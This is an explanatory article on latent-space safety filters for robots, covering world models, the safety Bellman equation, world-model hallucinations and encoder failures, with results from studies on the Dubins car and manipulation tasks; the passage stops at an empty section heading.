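# World-model hallucination and epistemic uncertainty in latent-space safety filters

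## How a safety filter works inside a learned world model

A safety filter is a program that checks each action a robot is about to take and replaces any that would lead to failure. The robot's ordinary controller, the task policy, carries out a job such as lifting a bag or driving to a goal. A second controller, the safety policy, only tries to avoid failure. The filter switches to the safety policy only when the task policy is about to make failure unavoidable.

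Classical safety filters use equations of motion that engineers write by hand. A latent-space safety filter instead uses a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images and other sensor readings into a compact vector, the latent state, and predicts how the robot's actions will change that vector. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents LatentSafe, the design that later filters build on. A world model learns from a finite set of recordings, so it can predict a plausible and harmless future when the robot's actions would actually lead to failure. Roboticists call this a hallucination, and a filter that relies on it lets the robot proceed.

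### From equations of motion to a world model

For a car that must not hit a wall, position, heading and speed describe the situation completely. Physics gives the next position for every steering command, and the distance to the wall measures how close the car is to failing. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, can then compute every state from which a crash is unavoidable, and the best evasive action in all the others. The standard solvers do this on a grid of states, and their memory and computing time grow exponentially with the number of variables. Engineers have therefore mostly applied the method to collision avoidance with a few hand-picked variables.

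An open bag of candy is much harder to describe. The bag folds as the robot arm lifts it, the candies roll over one another, and the cameras cannot see most of them. A short list of numbers cannot describe the situation, a usable simulator may not exist, and nobody has a formula for the distance to a spill. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) points out that modern robot policies nevertheless act in such settings directly from camera images, where the assumptions of classical filters do not hold. People can easily tell from a picture whether there is candy on the table. LatentSafe needs only those judgments and recordings of the robot acting well and badly.

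The world model learns from these recordings, which are sequences of observations and actions, and it has two main parts. The latent dynamics take the current latent state and an action and predict the next latent state. The encoder takes that prediction together with the new camera image and produces a corrected latent state. In the notation of Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, with o for the observation, a for the action and a hat for a prediction:

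ẑₜ ~ f(zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)  (dynamics)

zₜ ~ E(ẑₜ, oₜ)  (encoder)

The predicted state ẑ is the prior latent state, because the model produces it before any observation arrives. The corrected state z is the posterior, which the model produces by adjusting ẑ using the observation. *AnySafe* (2025), a paper on latent filters that accept new safety constraints at run time, notes that this description fits a wide range of world models.

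The model can also run without observations. It feeds each prior back into the dynamics as though it were a posterior, together with a new action, and predicts again. The resulting sequence is called an imagined rollout. Imagined rollouts are an attractive way to learn about failure because they use no robot time and break nothing, but the model receives no images to correct its predictions.

Many experiments in this field use the recurrent state-space model (RSSM). *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced it with a latent state made of two parts, a deterministic memory h that a recurrent network updates at every step and a random variable z sampled from a distribution that depends on h. A purely deterministic model cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner can easily exploit its mistakes. A purely random model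 has trouble retaining information over many steps. The paper's experiments indicated that good planning needed both parts.

Cao and Bansal used DreamerV3, the version of the architecture that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Its memory update is hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). The prior depends only on hₜ, while the posterior also depends on the new observation. During training, a decoder learns to reconstruct the observation from the latent state, which forces the encoder to keep information about the image. A second term in the training objective brings the prior and posterior closer together by reducing their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This trains the dynamics to predict what the encoder will infer. If this term were too strong, the encoder could discard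 the image's contents, since an empty latent state is trivial to predict. DreamerV3 therefore stops applying the term once the divergence falls below a fixed level.

### Turning failure labels into a margin function

A world model predicts what comes next but doesn't classify it as safe or unsafe. The filter does this using a margin function, ℓ(z), which is negative when the latent state z represents a failure and positive otherwise. The latent states with a negative margin make up the failure set.

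In the car example, the margin could be the distance to the wall. For a spill, people label each recorded image as failed or not. The encoder converts the images to latent states, and a small network learns to output a positive value for the safe ones and a negative value for the failed ones. In their control-barrier paper, Nakamura and colleagues explain that they chose labels because marking an image as a failure is far easier than assigning it a number for how close the robot is to failing. The method assumes that the failure is visible in the observation.

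A network trained on yes-or-no labels learns the sign of the margin well, but its output tends to sit near one extreme and then jump to the other at the boundary. Steep margins lead to steep safety values, which barely distinguish riskier actions from safer ones until the last moment. In the same group's simulated drives, the largest single-step jump averaged 1.2 for an ordinary classifier. Penalizing steep changes during training cut this to 0.17 without extra labels and left the sign about as accurate.

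Designers also differ on where in training they use the labels. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three approaches: training the classifier on top of a frozen world model, adding the labels to the world model's training objective, and training a separate encoder only for safety. In all three, the filter can distinguish only situations that the encoder represents differently.

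### The safety Bellman equation

The margin describes only the present moment. For example, an arm may have jerked the bag upward so fast that a spill is certain, even though every candy is still inside and the margin is positive. That state is outside the failure set but inside the unsafe set, which contains the states from which failure is unavoidable. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) calls the unsafe set the backward reachable set, a term from control theory.

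To find the unsafe set, the filter needs a safety value function V(z), defined as the worst margin still to come if the robot acts as safely as it can from z. A negative value means that the robot will fail whatever it does. The function satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

Here ℓ(z) is the current margin, and z′ is the latent state that the dynamics predict after action a. The maximum picks the safest available action. The minimum keeps the lowest margin along the path, so a later recovery cannot cancel a failure. It could in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximize the sum of its rewards over time.

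In an invented example of the equation, a gripper holds an open bag on a table, with a margin of 0.8. It can lift the bag or slide it. Lifting tilts the bag, with a margin of 0.6, after which every action causes a spill and leaves the margin at −0.4 permanently. Sliding leads to a moving bag with a margin of 0.5 and then to a bag near the table's edge, where it can stay indefinitely with a margin of 0.3.

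The calculation runs backward. The spilled bag has value −0.4 and the bag at the edge has value 0.3. The tilted bag has value min{0.6, −0.4} = −0.4, so it is unsafe although nothing has spilled yet. The sliding bag has value min{0.5, 0.3} = 0.3. At the start the robot can choose the better branch, which gives min{0.8, max(−0.4, 0.3)} = 0.3, so the starting state is safe if the robot slides the bag.

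This equation is awkward for a learning algorithm, because it has false solutions. Suppose that no margin is ever below −1. If V were −5 everywhere, both sides would equal −5 and the equation would hold, however safe the robot really was. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, showed how a discounted version lets reinforcement learning approximate the safe set:

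V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the probability that the episode continues for another step. Otherwise, the episode stops and only the present margin counts. The discounted update is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two candidate value functions shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single value function, which approaches the true safety value as γ approaches 1. Fisac and colleagues checked learned results against analytic and numerical solutions, and also learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

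Discounting changes the numbers in the example, and too much of it changes the verdict.

| State | Margin | V without discount | V at γ = 0.9 | V at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag at rest (start) | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Tilted bag | 0.6 | −0.40 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| Spilled bag | −0.4 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Sliding bag | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Bag near the edge | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

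At γ = 0.5, the tilted bag gets a positive value even though a spill is unavoidable. Even γ = 0.9 is too low for more distant failures. If the margin stayed at 0.6 on the way to the spill, an unavoidable spill five steps ahead would still produce a very slightly positive value, whereas at γ = 0.99 the sign would stay correct for up to 50 steps. Practitioners therefore raise γ toward 1 as training proceeds. Learning is also slow because each update propagates information about a failure back by only one step, and Chen and colleagues note that errors in the early estimates propagate too.

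A latent state can have 512 dimensions or more, which is too many for a grid, so latent filters use actor-critic reinforcement learning. It trains two networks together, an actor (the safety policy) and a critic that estimates the safety value. The actor proposes an action from a latent state, the world model predicts the next latent state, and the margin function scores the result. The critic then moves its estimate toward the right-hand side of the discounted equation, and the actor shifts toward actions that the critic rates as safer. This training happens entirely in imagined rollouts, so it can't spill real candy, but no real observations correct the critic.

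### Switching between policies at run time

On the robot, each time step begins with a new image, which the encoder combines with the prior to produce the current latent state. The task policy proposes an action. The dynamics predict the latent state to which that action would lead, the critic evaluates it, and the filter applies a simple rule:

- if V(ẑₜ₊₁) > δ, the robot executes the task policy's action;
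- if V(ẑₜ₊₁) ≤ δ, the robot executes the safety policy's action.

The threshold δ is a small buffer against errors in the learned value. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, set it to 0.1 in a simulated block-pulling task. With δ at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the filter in the candy example would reject the lift, whose predicted value is −0.30, and the safety policy would slide the bag instead.

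Errors in the world model affect both the critic, which learned from imagined rollouts, and the check itself, because the filter evaluates a predicted state before camera images can confirm it.

A switching filter either leaves the robot's action unchanged or replaces it entirely, so it can keep the robot safe without helping it finish the task. Nakamura and colleagues used one as a baseline in a hardware test of LatentCBF, a filter that makes small corrections to actions instead of switching. The robot had to pick up an open bag of Skittles, with 20 trials from each of three starting arrangements. Without a filter, it spilled in 62% of trials and succeeded in 38%. With the switching filter, it never spilled, but it stalled in 62% of trials and its success rate stayed at 38%.

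### The Dubins car

On a real candy bag nobody can check whether the learned unsafe set is correct, because nobody knows the true one. Researchers therefore begin with the Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle that moves at a fixed speed and can only choose how sharply to turn. Three numbers describe it: two for position and one for heading. With speed v, time step Δt and turn rate a, the car moves as follows:

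pₓ ← pₓ + Δt · v cos θ

p_y ← p_y + Δt · v sin θ

θ ← θ + Δt · a

In the setup of Seo and colleagues, the car drives at 1 metre per second in steps of 0.05 seconds, and it can go straight or turn left or right at 1.25 radians per second. In one of their tests, it must avoid a circular obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. The car cannot brake and its tightest circle has a radius of 0.8 metres, so the unsafe set extends well beyond the obstacle to include states where the car has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. From these figures, a car heading straight for the center must begin to turn about half a metre before the obstacle's edge, or roughly ten time steps before impact.

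Because the car's state has only three dimensions, a grid-based solver can compute the true safety value for every position and heading. The latent filter's world model instead receives the car's actions and images of the scene, plus the heading in some versions, and must infer the rest. Comparing the filter's classifications with the grid solution shows how often the filter labels a state safe when failure is unavoidable, which is the most important error to measure.

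### What LatentSafe achieved

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy aimed to extend reachability analysis to failures that are hard or impossible to specify by hand. One of their tasks was the open bag of Skittles, which the LatentCBF study later reused. Their filter uses images from a camera on the robot's wrist and an external camera, and it learns to predict and prevent spills without any equations for the bag or the candies. Later studies from the same laboratory used this design as a baseline, and their results show how well it works on easy and hard tasks.

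In the easy case, a Dubins car in a small simulated world, a filter that learns from images can prevent nearly all collisions. For their LatentCBF experiments, Nakamura and colleagues used two circular obstacles and a task policy trained on both safe and unsafe driving. Without a filter, the policy avoided collision in 41% of 100 runs. A switching filter with an ordinary classifier margin, the LatentSafe recipe, raised this to 97%. The filter's margin function had an F1 score of 0.981, a measure that combines missed and false detections and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

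Manipulation is harder. In a simulated task designed by Seo and colleagues, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. They trained the world model on 3,000 recordings of safe and unsafe attempts. Over 1,000 random starting conditions, the unfiltered task policy failed 41% of the time and finished safely 58% of the time. With the LatentSafe filter, it failed 30% of the time and finished safely 68% of the time. They found that LatentSafe overestimated the safety of actions unlike those in its training data.

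No theorem bounds these failure rates. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability gives guarantees when the dynamics and the failure set are exactly right, but a latent filter learns both through training. It also learns an approximate solution to the Bellman equation. An error in any of the three can let a dangerous action through.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

LatentSafe's switching rule has no term for how much the filter should trust a prediction. A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons, and each calls for a different response.

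Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or hidden information, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. For example, if the camera images don't show how the candies lie inside the bag, two lifts that look identical may end differently.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. A world model trained on recordings that never show a block tower falling to the left has little basis for predicting such a fall, but adding a few dozen examples might be enough to correct this.

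The second kind is the main concern for a filter trained on limited recordings. Seo and colleagues accounted for this kind in UNISafe, a successor to LatentSafe that counts transitions with high epistemic uncertainty as failures.

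## Why the world model imagines safe futures where it has no data

A hallucination in a world model is an output that looks plausible but does not match what the real system is like or would do. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, give a formal definition for predictions. From a state z, the real system can reach some set of next states R(z) if it may take any action, and a smaller set R(z, a) if it takes the action a. A predicted next state is a hallucination if it lies outside R(z, a), which can happen in two ways:

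- The predicted state lies outside R(z), so no action could produce it. For example, a car passes through a wall.
- The predicted state lies inside R(z) but outside R(z, a), so a different action would lead there. For example, a car turns left after a command to turn right.

Under this definition, a wrong prediction is not always a hallucination. If a candy could roll either way, a model that predicts it will roll left when it rolls right has still predicted a possible outcome. Nobody can observe R directly on a real robot. Alrasheed and colleagues worked in deterministic simulations, where each action has only one outcome, so a large prediction error is good evidence of a hallucination.

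The dangerous case for a safety filter is a hallucination in which the predicted state is safe and the real one is a failure.

### The car that jumps out of the obstacle

Seo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Dubins car that must avoid a gray circle and a purple rectangle. Their world model learned from images and steering commands, but none of its training recordings showed the car entering the rectangle. When the model imagined the result of actions that would drive the car into the rectangle, the imagined car jumped out of it to a safe place. A real Dubins car moves only a short, fixed distance per step, so no action could produce this jump.

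The filter will be wrong here even if the margin function is perfectly accurate. After the jump, each imagined state shows a car driving in open space, so the margin function correctly gives it a positive value. Because no later state on the imagined path has a low margin, the safety Bellman equation assigns a positive safety value to an action that causes a crash. Checking whether the predicted state looks unfamiliar does not help much, because open-space driving is the most common behavior in the training data.

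Gaps in the training data can make a filter miss hazards absent from that data and also fail to prevent hazards the data includes. Seo and colleagues tested these problems separately.

For the unseen hazard, the car counted as failed whenever it strayed more than 0.6 metres above or below the center line of the map. The training data held 1,000 safe drives that never strayed that far. A filter that uses only known failures has no examples of this hazard, so it cannot learn to avoid it.

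The known hazard was a circular obstacle, and the filter was given labeled crashes. The data combined 1,000 expert drives, which never entered the unsafe set, with 50 random drives, some of which did. LatentSafe still classified 30% of the truly unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. The labels show what a crash looks like, but the world model also has to predict which maneuvers lead to one, and the data included few examples of those maneuvers.

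The errors mattered mainly close to the obstacle. Across about 10,000 safe starting states, LatentSafe's safety policy avoided a crash 98% of the time and UNISafe's 97%. In 181 harder cases, where the car was still safe but pointed toward the obstacle, LatentSafe's policy avoided a crash 63% of the time and UNISafe's 82%.

### Training data contain mostly safe outcomes

Both the training data and the way the filter uses the world model tend to bias the model's errors toward predicting safe outcomes. If the errors were equally likely in either direction, the filter would be too cautious about as often as it was too permissive.

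In the circular-obstacle data, 98.5% of the recorded states were safe. The expert driver also took only safe actions at the boundary of the unsafe set, so whenever an expert drive came close to the obstacle, the car avoided it. A network that maps unfamiliar inputs to familiar outputs will usually predict that a car too close to turn away will avoid the obstacle too.

Large robot models trained mostly on successful demonstrations make similar errors. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robotic world models, describes a case where a humanoid robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the world model generated a video of the robot lifting it cleanly. *MiraBench* attributes this error to the model's training data, which contained mostly successes.

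Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured this optimism on action sequences they had confirmed to fail. In one set of simulated tabletop tasks, a model fine-tuned on the official data predicted success for 80% of 484 failing sequences. They then altered successful demonstrations, for example by making the gripper release too early, and ran each one to see whether it failed. Fine-tuning on the results reduced the figure to 30–43% in four separately trained models. On a physical arm, the share of failures the model predicted as successes fell from 90% to 33%.

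The errors sometimes go in the opposite direction. On another set of tasks in the same study, the model wrongly predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but it also predicted failure for more than 99% of successes. A low rate of false successes doesn't by itself show that a model can tell success from failure.

The model's architecture may add to the bias. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) found that imagined rollouts in an RSSM tend to drift toward regions of latent space that the training data cover well, and that the model overestimates the rewards of these rollouts. The study measured rewards, not safety margins, but if most of the well-covered regions are safe, the same drift would make dangerous actions look safe.

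### The maximum over actions selects overestimates

The safety Bellman equation gives each state the value of its best action. Even if the model's errors average zero for every action, the model is likely to have overestimated the safety of the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose that a state offers ten actions, each with a true value of −0.2, so the robot will fail whatever it does. Suppose also that the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. The largest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.54, so the expected value of the best estimate is:

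−0.2 + 0.3 × 1.54 ≈ +0.26

The unsafe state now appears safe. With a filter threshold of 0.1, a single action's estimate would exceed the threshold about 16% of the time, but the best of the ten would do so about 82% of the time. The problem gets worse with more choices, as the expected best estimate rises from about +0.05 with three actions to about +0.55 with a hundred.

The bias also grows with the size of the errors, which tend to be larger where data is missing. If the model had enough data on these actions to reduce the standard deviation of its errors to 0.1, the expected best estimate would be about −0.05, so the state would still count as unsafe on average.

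Real errors are correlated because similar actions lead to similar predictions. This weakens the effect, and if all ten actions shared one error, there would be no bias. The minimum in the Bellman equation also limits the bias by preventing overestimates from hiding a failure that the margin function already detects. Overestimates can still hide a future failure, and each update then passes the inflated value back to earlier states, where the filter takes another maximum.

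For the car, Seo and colleagues used Double DQN, one of reinforcement learning's standard remedies for overestimation by the critic. It selects an action with one network and evaluates it with another, so that the same random error does not affect both steps. But both networks learn from the same world model, so if the model imagines the car jumping to safety, both will learn that the action is safe.

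*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) shows that selecting overestimates can make plans worse. The paper's planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that the world model predicts will end closest to the goal, samples new sequences around those, and repeats. In a task called Wall, where an agent must pass through a door into another room, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept falling throughout. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the planner had solved at some point.

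Limiting the planner to the range of actions in the training data reduced that figure to 37%. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the limit left the corresponding figure at 16%, because nearly all the actions were already within range and the model mispredicted their combination. The problem varied widely between settings. In six of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, the final plan lost at most 8% of the problems already solved. These planners aim to reach a goal rather than to stay safe, but training a safety policy to maximize predicted value creates the same opportunity to exploit errors.

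### Three kinds of hallucination

Hansen and Wang's *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) is the most extensive study of where hallucinations occur. They built MMBench2, a dataset of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, navigation and arcade games. The dataset records every action and reward, and every task has a working simulator, so they could compare imagined futures with real ones and collect more data where needed. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten.

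Their model follows Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3 that replaces the recurrent network with a transformer. A tokenizer, made up of an encoder and a decoder, converts images to latent states and back. The dynamics model generates each new latent state by starting from random noise and refining it in several steps. Hansen and Wang identified three kinds of hallucination, each linked to a different part of this process:

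- **Perceptual hallucination** occurs before the model predicts anything. Given a maze that it has never seen, the tokenizer may reproduce the agent and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- **Action-ignoring hallucination** occurs when the predicted future barely depends on the action. To detect it, Hansen and Wang shuffled the actions between examples and checked whether the prediction error rose. If it rose by less than 10%, they counted the actions as ignored.
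- **Scene-diverging hallucination** occurs when a rollout of several steps includes a physically implausible event. In the video game Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

Each kind of hallucination would affect a safety filter differently. A perceptual hallucination gives the filter the wrong starting state, so the filter would evaluate the wrong situation even if the model's dynamics were perfect. If the model ignores actions, every action receives nearly the same safety value, and the filter cannot distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. The Dubins car's jump out of the rectangle resembles a scene-diverging hallucination.

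### Predicting hallucinations while the model runs

Hansen and Wang developed three warning signals that need no labels and no additional training:

- The round-trip residual measures how much a predicted latent state changes when the tokenizer decodes it to an image and encodes it again. In symbols, it is ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖.
- Flow instability measures how much the predicted result keeps changing during the later refinement steps.
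- Inter-seed variance measures how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise. It can also be high when the real outcome is random.

Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals even when the model is accurate, so the researchers divided each signal by the amount of motion.

Hansen and Wang tested the three signals on about 9,000 sequences held out of training. They scored each rollout by how much better it matched the real video than simply repeating the last real frame. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with this score, so higher signals went with worse rollouts.

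They also tested whether the signals could identify the tasks on which the model ignored actions or the scene diverged, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. The signals' AUROC was 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for diverging scenes. But the amount of motion alone reached 0.93 for diverging scenes, so the signals added little there. These results also compare whole tasks, while a safety filter has to judge one action at a time.

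### Reducing hallucinations with better data

Of the 200 training tasks, the 20 largest supplied 26% of all frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. Hansen and Wang continued training with each task sampled equally often, which they call coverage-aware training. On held-out recordings from these tasks, rollout quality improved by an average of 0.88 decibels over the original model, predictions became more sensitive to actions, and all three warning signals fell.

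Equal sampling can't add data for tasks the model has never seen. On the ten unseen tasks, rollouts remained more than 12 decibels worse than repeating the last frame, with or without coverage-aware training. Hansen and Wang therefore collected 50 new trajectories per task and compared several ways of choosing the actions. In the curiosity method, the world model imagines several possible trajectories, and the simulator runs the one with the highest predicted hallucination.

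| Source of the 50 trajectories per task | Rollout quality compared with repeating the last frame (dB) | Task score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No new data, after coverage-aware training | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| No movement | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |

Fifty trajectories per task were enough to make the imagined videos much more accurate. Task scores, which come from planning with the model, improved less consistently. Training on random actions produced much better videos but a lower task score than using no new data, so video quality is a poor guide to how well a model works for planning. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so small differences may be due to chance. The large gains in video quality also required retraining the tokenizer, because updating the dynamics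 alone left the rollouts about 11 decibels worse than repeating the last frame.

Curiosity-driven exploration is harder to use for a safety filter because it sends the robot into the situations that its model predicts least reliably. This is harmless in a simulator, but on real hardware those situations include the failures that the filter is supposed to prevent, which is also why recordings of them are scarce.

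### Is hallucination mainly a problem of data coverage?

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is primarily a data-coverage problem. Better coverage reduced hallucination in their experiments, but they ran them all in simulation with a single model size. They note that the results may not carry over to models with billions of parameters, or to real robots with noisy sensors and a partial view of the scene. They also did not test a safety filter.

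Seo and colleagues ran a small test of how data coverage affects filters. They kept the 1,000 expert drives around the circular obstacle and varied the number of random drives. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages a filter's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Random drives | Unsafe share of the data | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
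| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 8.9% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With enough unsafe examples, LatentSafe caught up with UNISafe, as the coverage explanation predicts. The improvement was uneven, with a drop at 100 drives. The extra data also improved the failure classifier, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from fewer hallucinations.

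The amount of data is a poor measure of coverage, because a thousand frames of the same movement add little. In Hansen and Wang's comparison, the number of frames per task was barely better than chance at identifying hallucinations, with AUROC scores of 0.60 for ignored actions and 0.53 for diverging scenes. Distance to the nearest training example did better, at 0.81 and 0.73, but still worse than the model's own warning signals.

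The kind of failure data matters too. Xu and colleagues compared their altered demonstrations with the same number of failures from a robot policy's own attempts. On average, the model scored successful actions 0.124 higher than failing ones after training on the altered demonstrations, but only 0.014 higher after training on the policy's failures. The altered demonstrations show different actions from the same starting point, so the model can learn how the action changes the outcome. This fits the coverage explanation if coverage means which combinations of states and actions the data includes, not just how many failures.

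Other causes are less clearly a lack of data. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, lists partial observability, model bias and unsuitable training objectives alongside incomplete data. Tian and colleagues traced the misleading plans in the Wall task to recorded positions that did not match the images. A model fine-tuned on corrected positions succeeded 82% of the time. Berger and colleagues suspect that the drift in RSSM rollouts comes from the architecture.

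The environment can also change after training. Cao and Bansal added a slippery zone in which a Dubins car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The model had been trained on similar positions and steering commands, but its predictions in the zone were wrong.

More data may also fail to help if the encoder maps a safe state and an unsafe one to the same latent state, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* points out.

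## How encoders make unfamiliar observations look familiar

The margin function, the critic and the safety policy receive only the latent state that the encoder makes from the camera image. If the encoder maps an unfamiliar scene to a familiar latent state, the filter treats the scene as familiar.

### From a strange image to an ordinary latent state

Suppose a robot has learned to drive around gray boxes on a bare floor, and now a glass bottle is in its path. The encoder can lose information about the bottle in several ways that reinforce one another.

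One cause is the limited capacity of the encoder's output. In Seo and colleagues' simulated block-pulling task, each observation includes two color images of 128 by 128 pixels, or about 98,000 numbers. The encoder reduces these to 32 variables with 32 possible classes each, which can hold at most 160 bits. No class is reserved for unfamiliar observations, so the encoder represents even the strangest image with classes it learned to use for familiar scenes. The combination of classes may be unusual, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

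Training determines how the encoder uses this limited capacity. It adjusts the encoder's weights to better reconstruct and predict recorded scenes. If no recording shows a bottle, failing to encode one has never increased the training loss.

Training also keeps an RSSM's corrected latent state close to the predicted one, so the encoder learns to depart from the prediction only where information in the image improves the reconstruction. If the model predicted bare floor and the bottle activates none of the encoder's learned features, the corrected latent state will stay close to the one for bare floor. Part of the latent state, the deterministic memory, does not depend on the current image. In Seo and colleagues' car experiments, this memory supplies 512 of the 544 numbers, so a new image can directly change only the other 32. The next prediction starts from this latent state, so it will probably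 be of bare floor again.

An unfamiliar image sometimes produces an unfamiliar latent state, which a filter can treat as a reason to halt the robot, but training does not ensure that it will.

### A new maze with old walls

Hansen and Wang describe a maze that their tokenizer redrew with walls from its training data. The tokenizer works on images alone, so an encoder can make this mistake even when no prediction is involved. It compresses about 150,000 pixel values into 4,096 numbers, and it learned to do this by filling in hidden patches of training images, which may encourage it to complete a new scene with familiar parts. The dynamics model then plans around the old walls, so a path through a real wall can look clear.

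Hansen and Wang measured the damage with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic score for how closely a reconstructed image matches the original. Each 10-decibel increase means the squared error is ten times smaller. They also tested four off-the-shelf tokenizers, which other groups had trained on far more images and video.

| Tokenizer | Seen tasks (dB) | Unseen tasks (dB) |
|---|---|---|
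| Hansen and Wang's, original | 38.29 | 17.34 |
| The same, after coverage-aware training | 38.93 | 17.12 |
| The same, after finetuning on the new tasks too | 39.66 | 38.04 |
| Wan 2.1 VAE | 36.45 | 36.62 |
| SD-VAE-MSE | 33.32 | 32.39 |
| Cosmos-CV8x8x8 | 32.80 | 32.72 |
| DC-AE-f32c32 | 31.49 | 32.15 |

The original tokenizer's 21-decibel drop means that its typical pixel error rose from 1% to about 14% of the brightness range. Rebalancing the old data did not help, but new recordings removed almost the whole gap. The off-the-shelf tokenizers scored about the same on both sets of tasks. They are the better choice for scenes nobody has recorded yet, but a specialized tokenizer does better once it has data from those scenes.

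These scores average over all pixels, so a high score does not prove that the encoder kept every hazard. If a reconstruction of a 224-by-224 image left out a 10-by-10-pixel object, with an error of half the brightness range at each of the object's pixels, but was otherwise perfect, it would still score about 33 decibels. Three of the off-the-shelf tokenizers scored lower than that on unseen tasks.

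### What the round-trip residual can miss

Hansen and Wang's round-trip residual measures how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded and re-encoded. It works when the predicted state is unlike anything the tokenizer produces for real images. The decoder might turn such a state into a smeared picture with half a wall, which the encoder would then map to a noticeably different latent state.

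Now suppose that the encoder maps the new maze to a latent state that describes an old one. That state decodes to a clean picture of the old maze, which the encoder maps back to nearly the same latent state. The residual is close to zero even though the walls are wrong, because the calculation starts from the predicted latent state and never uses the camera image.

Real mistakes are usually less clear-cut than this. On the ten unseen tasks, the original model's residual averaged 3.86. After Hansen and Wang finetuned both the tokenizer and the dynamics, it fell to between 0.98 and 1.49, depending on the new data. When they finetuned only the dynamics, it was about 4.2. The residual therefore tends to be higher when the tokenizer has not been finetuned for the new tasks, but an average over tasks cannot show how many individual unfamiliar frames still get a low residual.

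A more direct check would compare the camera image with its reconstruction. That would expose the wrong walls, which cover much of the picture, but a small missing object would barely change the score.

### Why the density of latent states is a poor novelty test

Another way to look for unfamiliar situations is to train a density model to estimate how common each latent state was in the training data, then have the filter treat rare states as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues tried this in their unseen-hazard test, where the Dubins car must stay near the center line. They trained a safety value function with each detector and compared its safety classifications with the exact grid solution.

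| What the detector measures | Safe states labeled safe | Unsafe states labeled unsafe | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the latent state | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Density of the latent state and action together | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Ensemble disagreement (UNISafe) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

When it used only the latent state, the filter labeled 44% of the unsafe states as safe. The cause is the same as when the imagined car jumped out of the rectangle. The world model predicts a familiar latent state, which the density model correctly scores as common.

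Adding the action helps because its combination with the car's position can be rare even when each is common. The recordings include cars near the edge of the permitted strip and cars turning left, but no cars that keep turning left near the left edge. Adding the action cut the missed unsafe states from 44% to 13%.

Density is also hard to estimate when the latent state is large. In the block-pulling task, where the latent state has 1,536 dimensions, the robot failed in 24% of trials with a density detector and in 20% with ensemble disagreement. Neither kind of density can recover information the encoder has lost. If the bottle is missing from the latent state, the detector scores "bare floor, drive forward", which is one of the most common combinations in the data.

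### When safe and unsafe situations share a latent state

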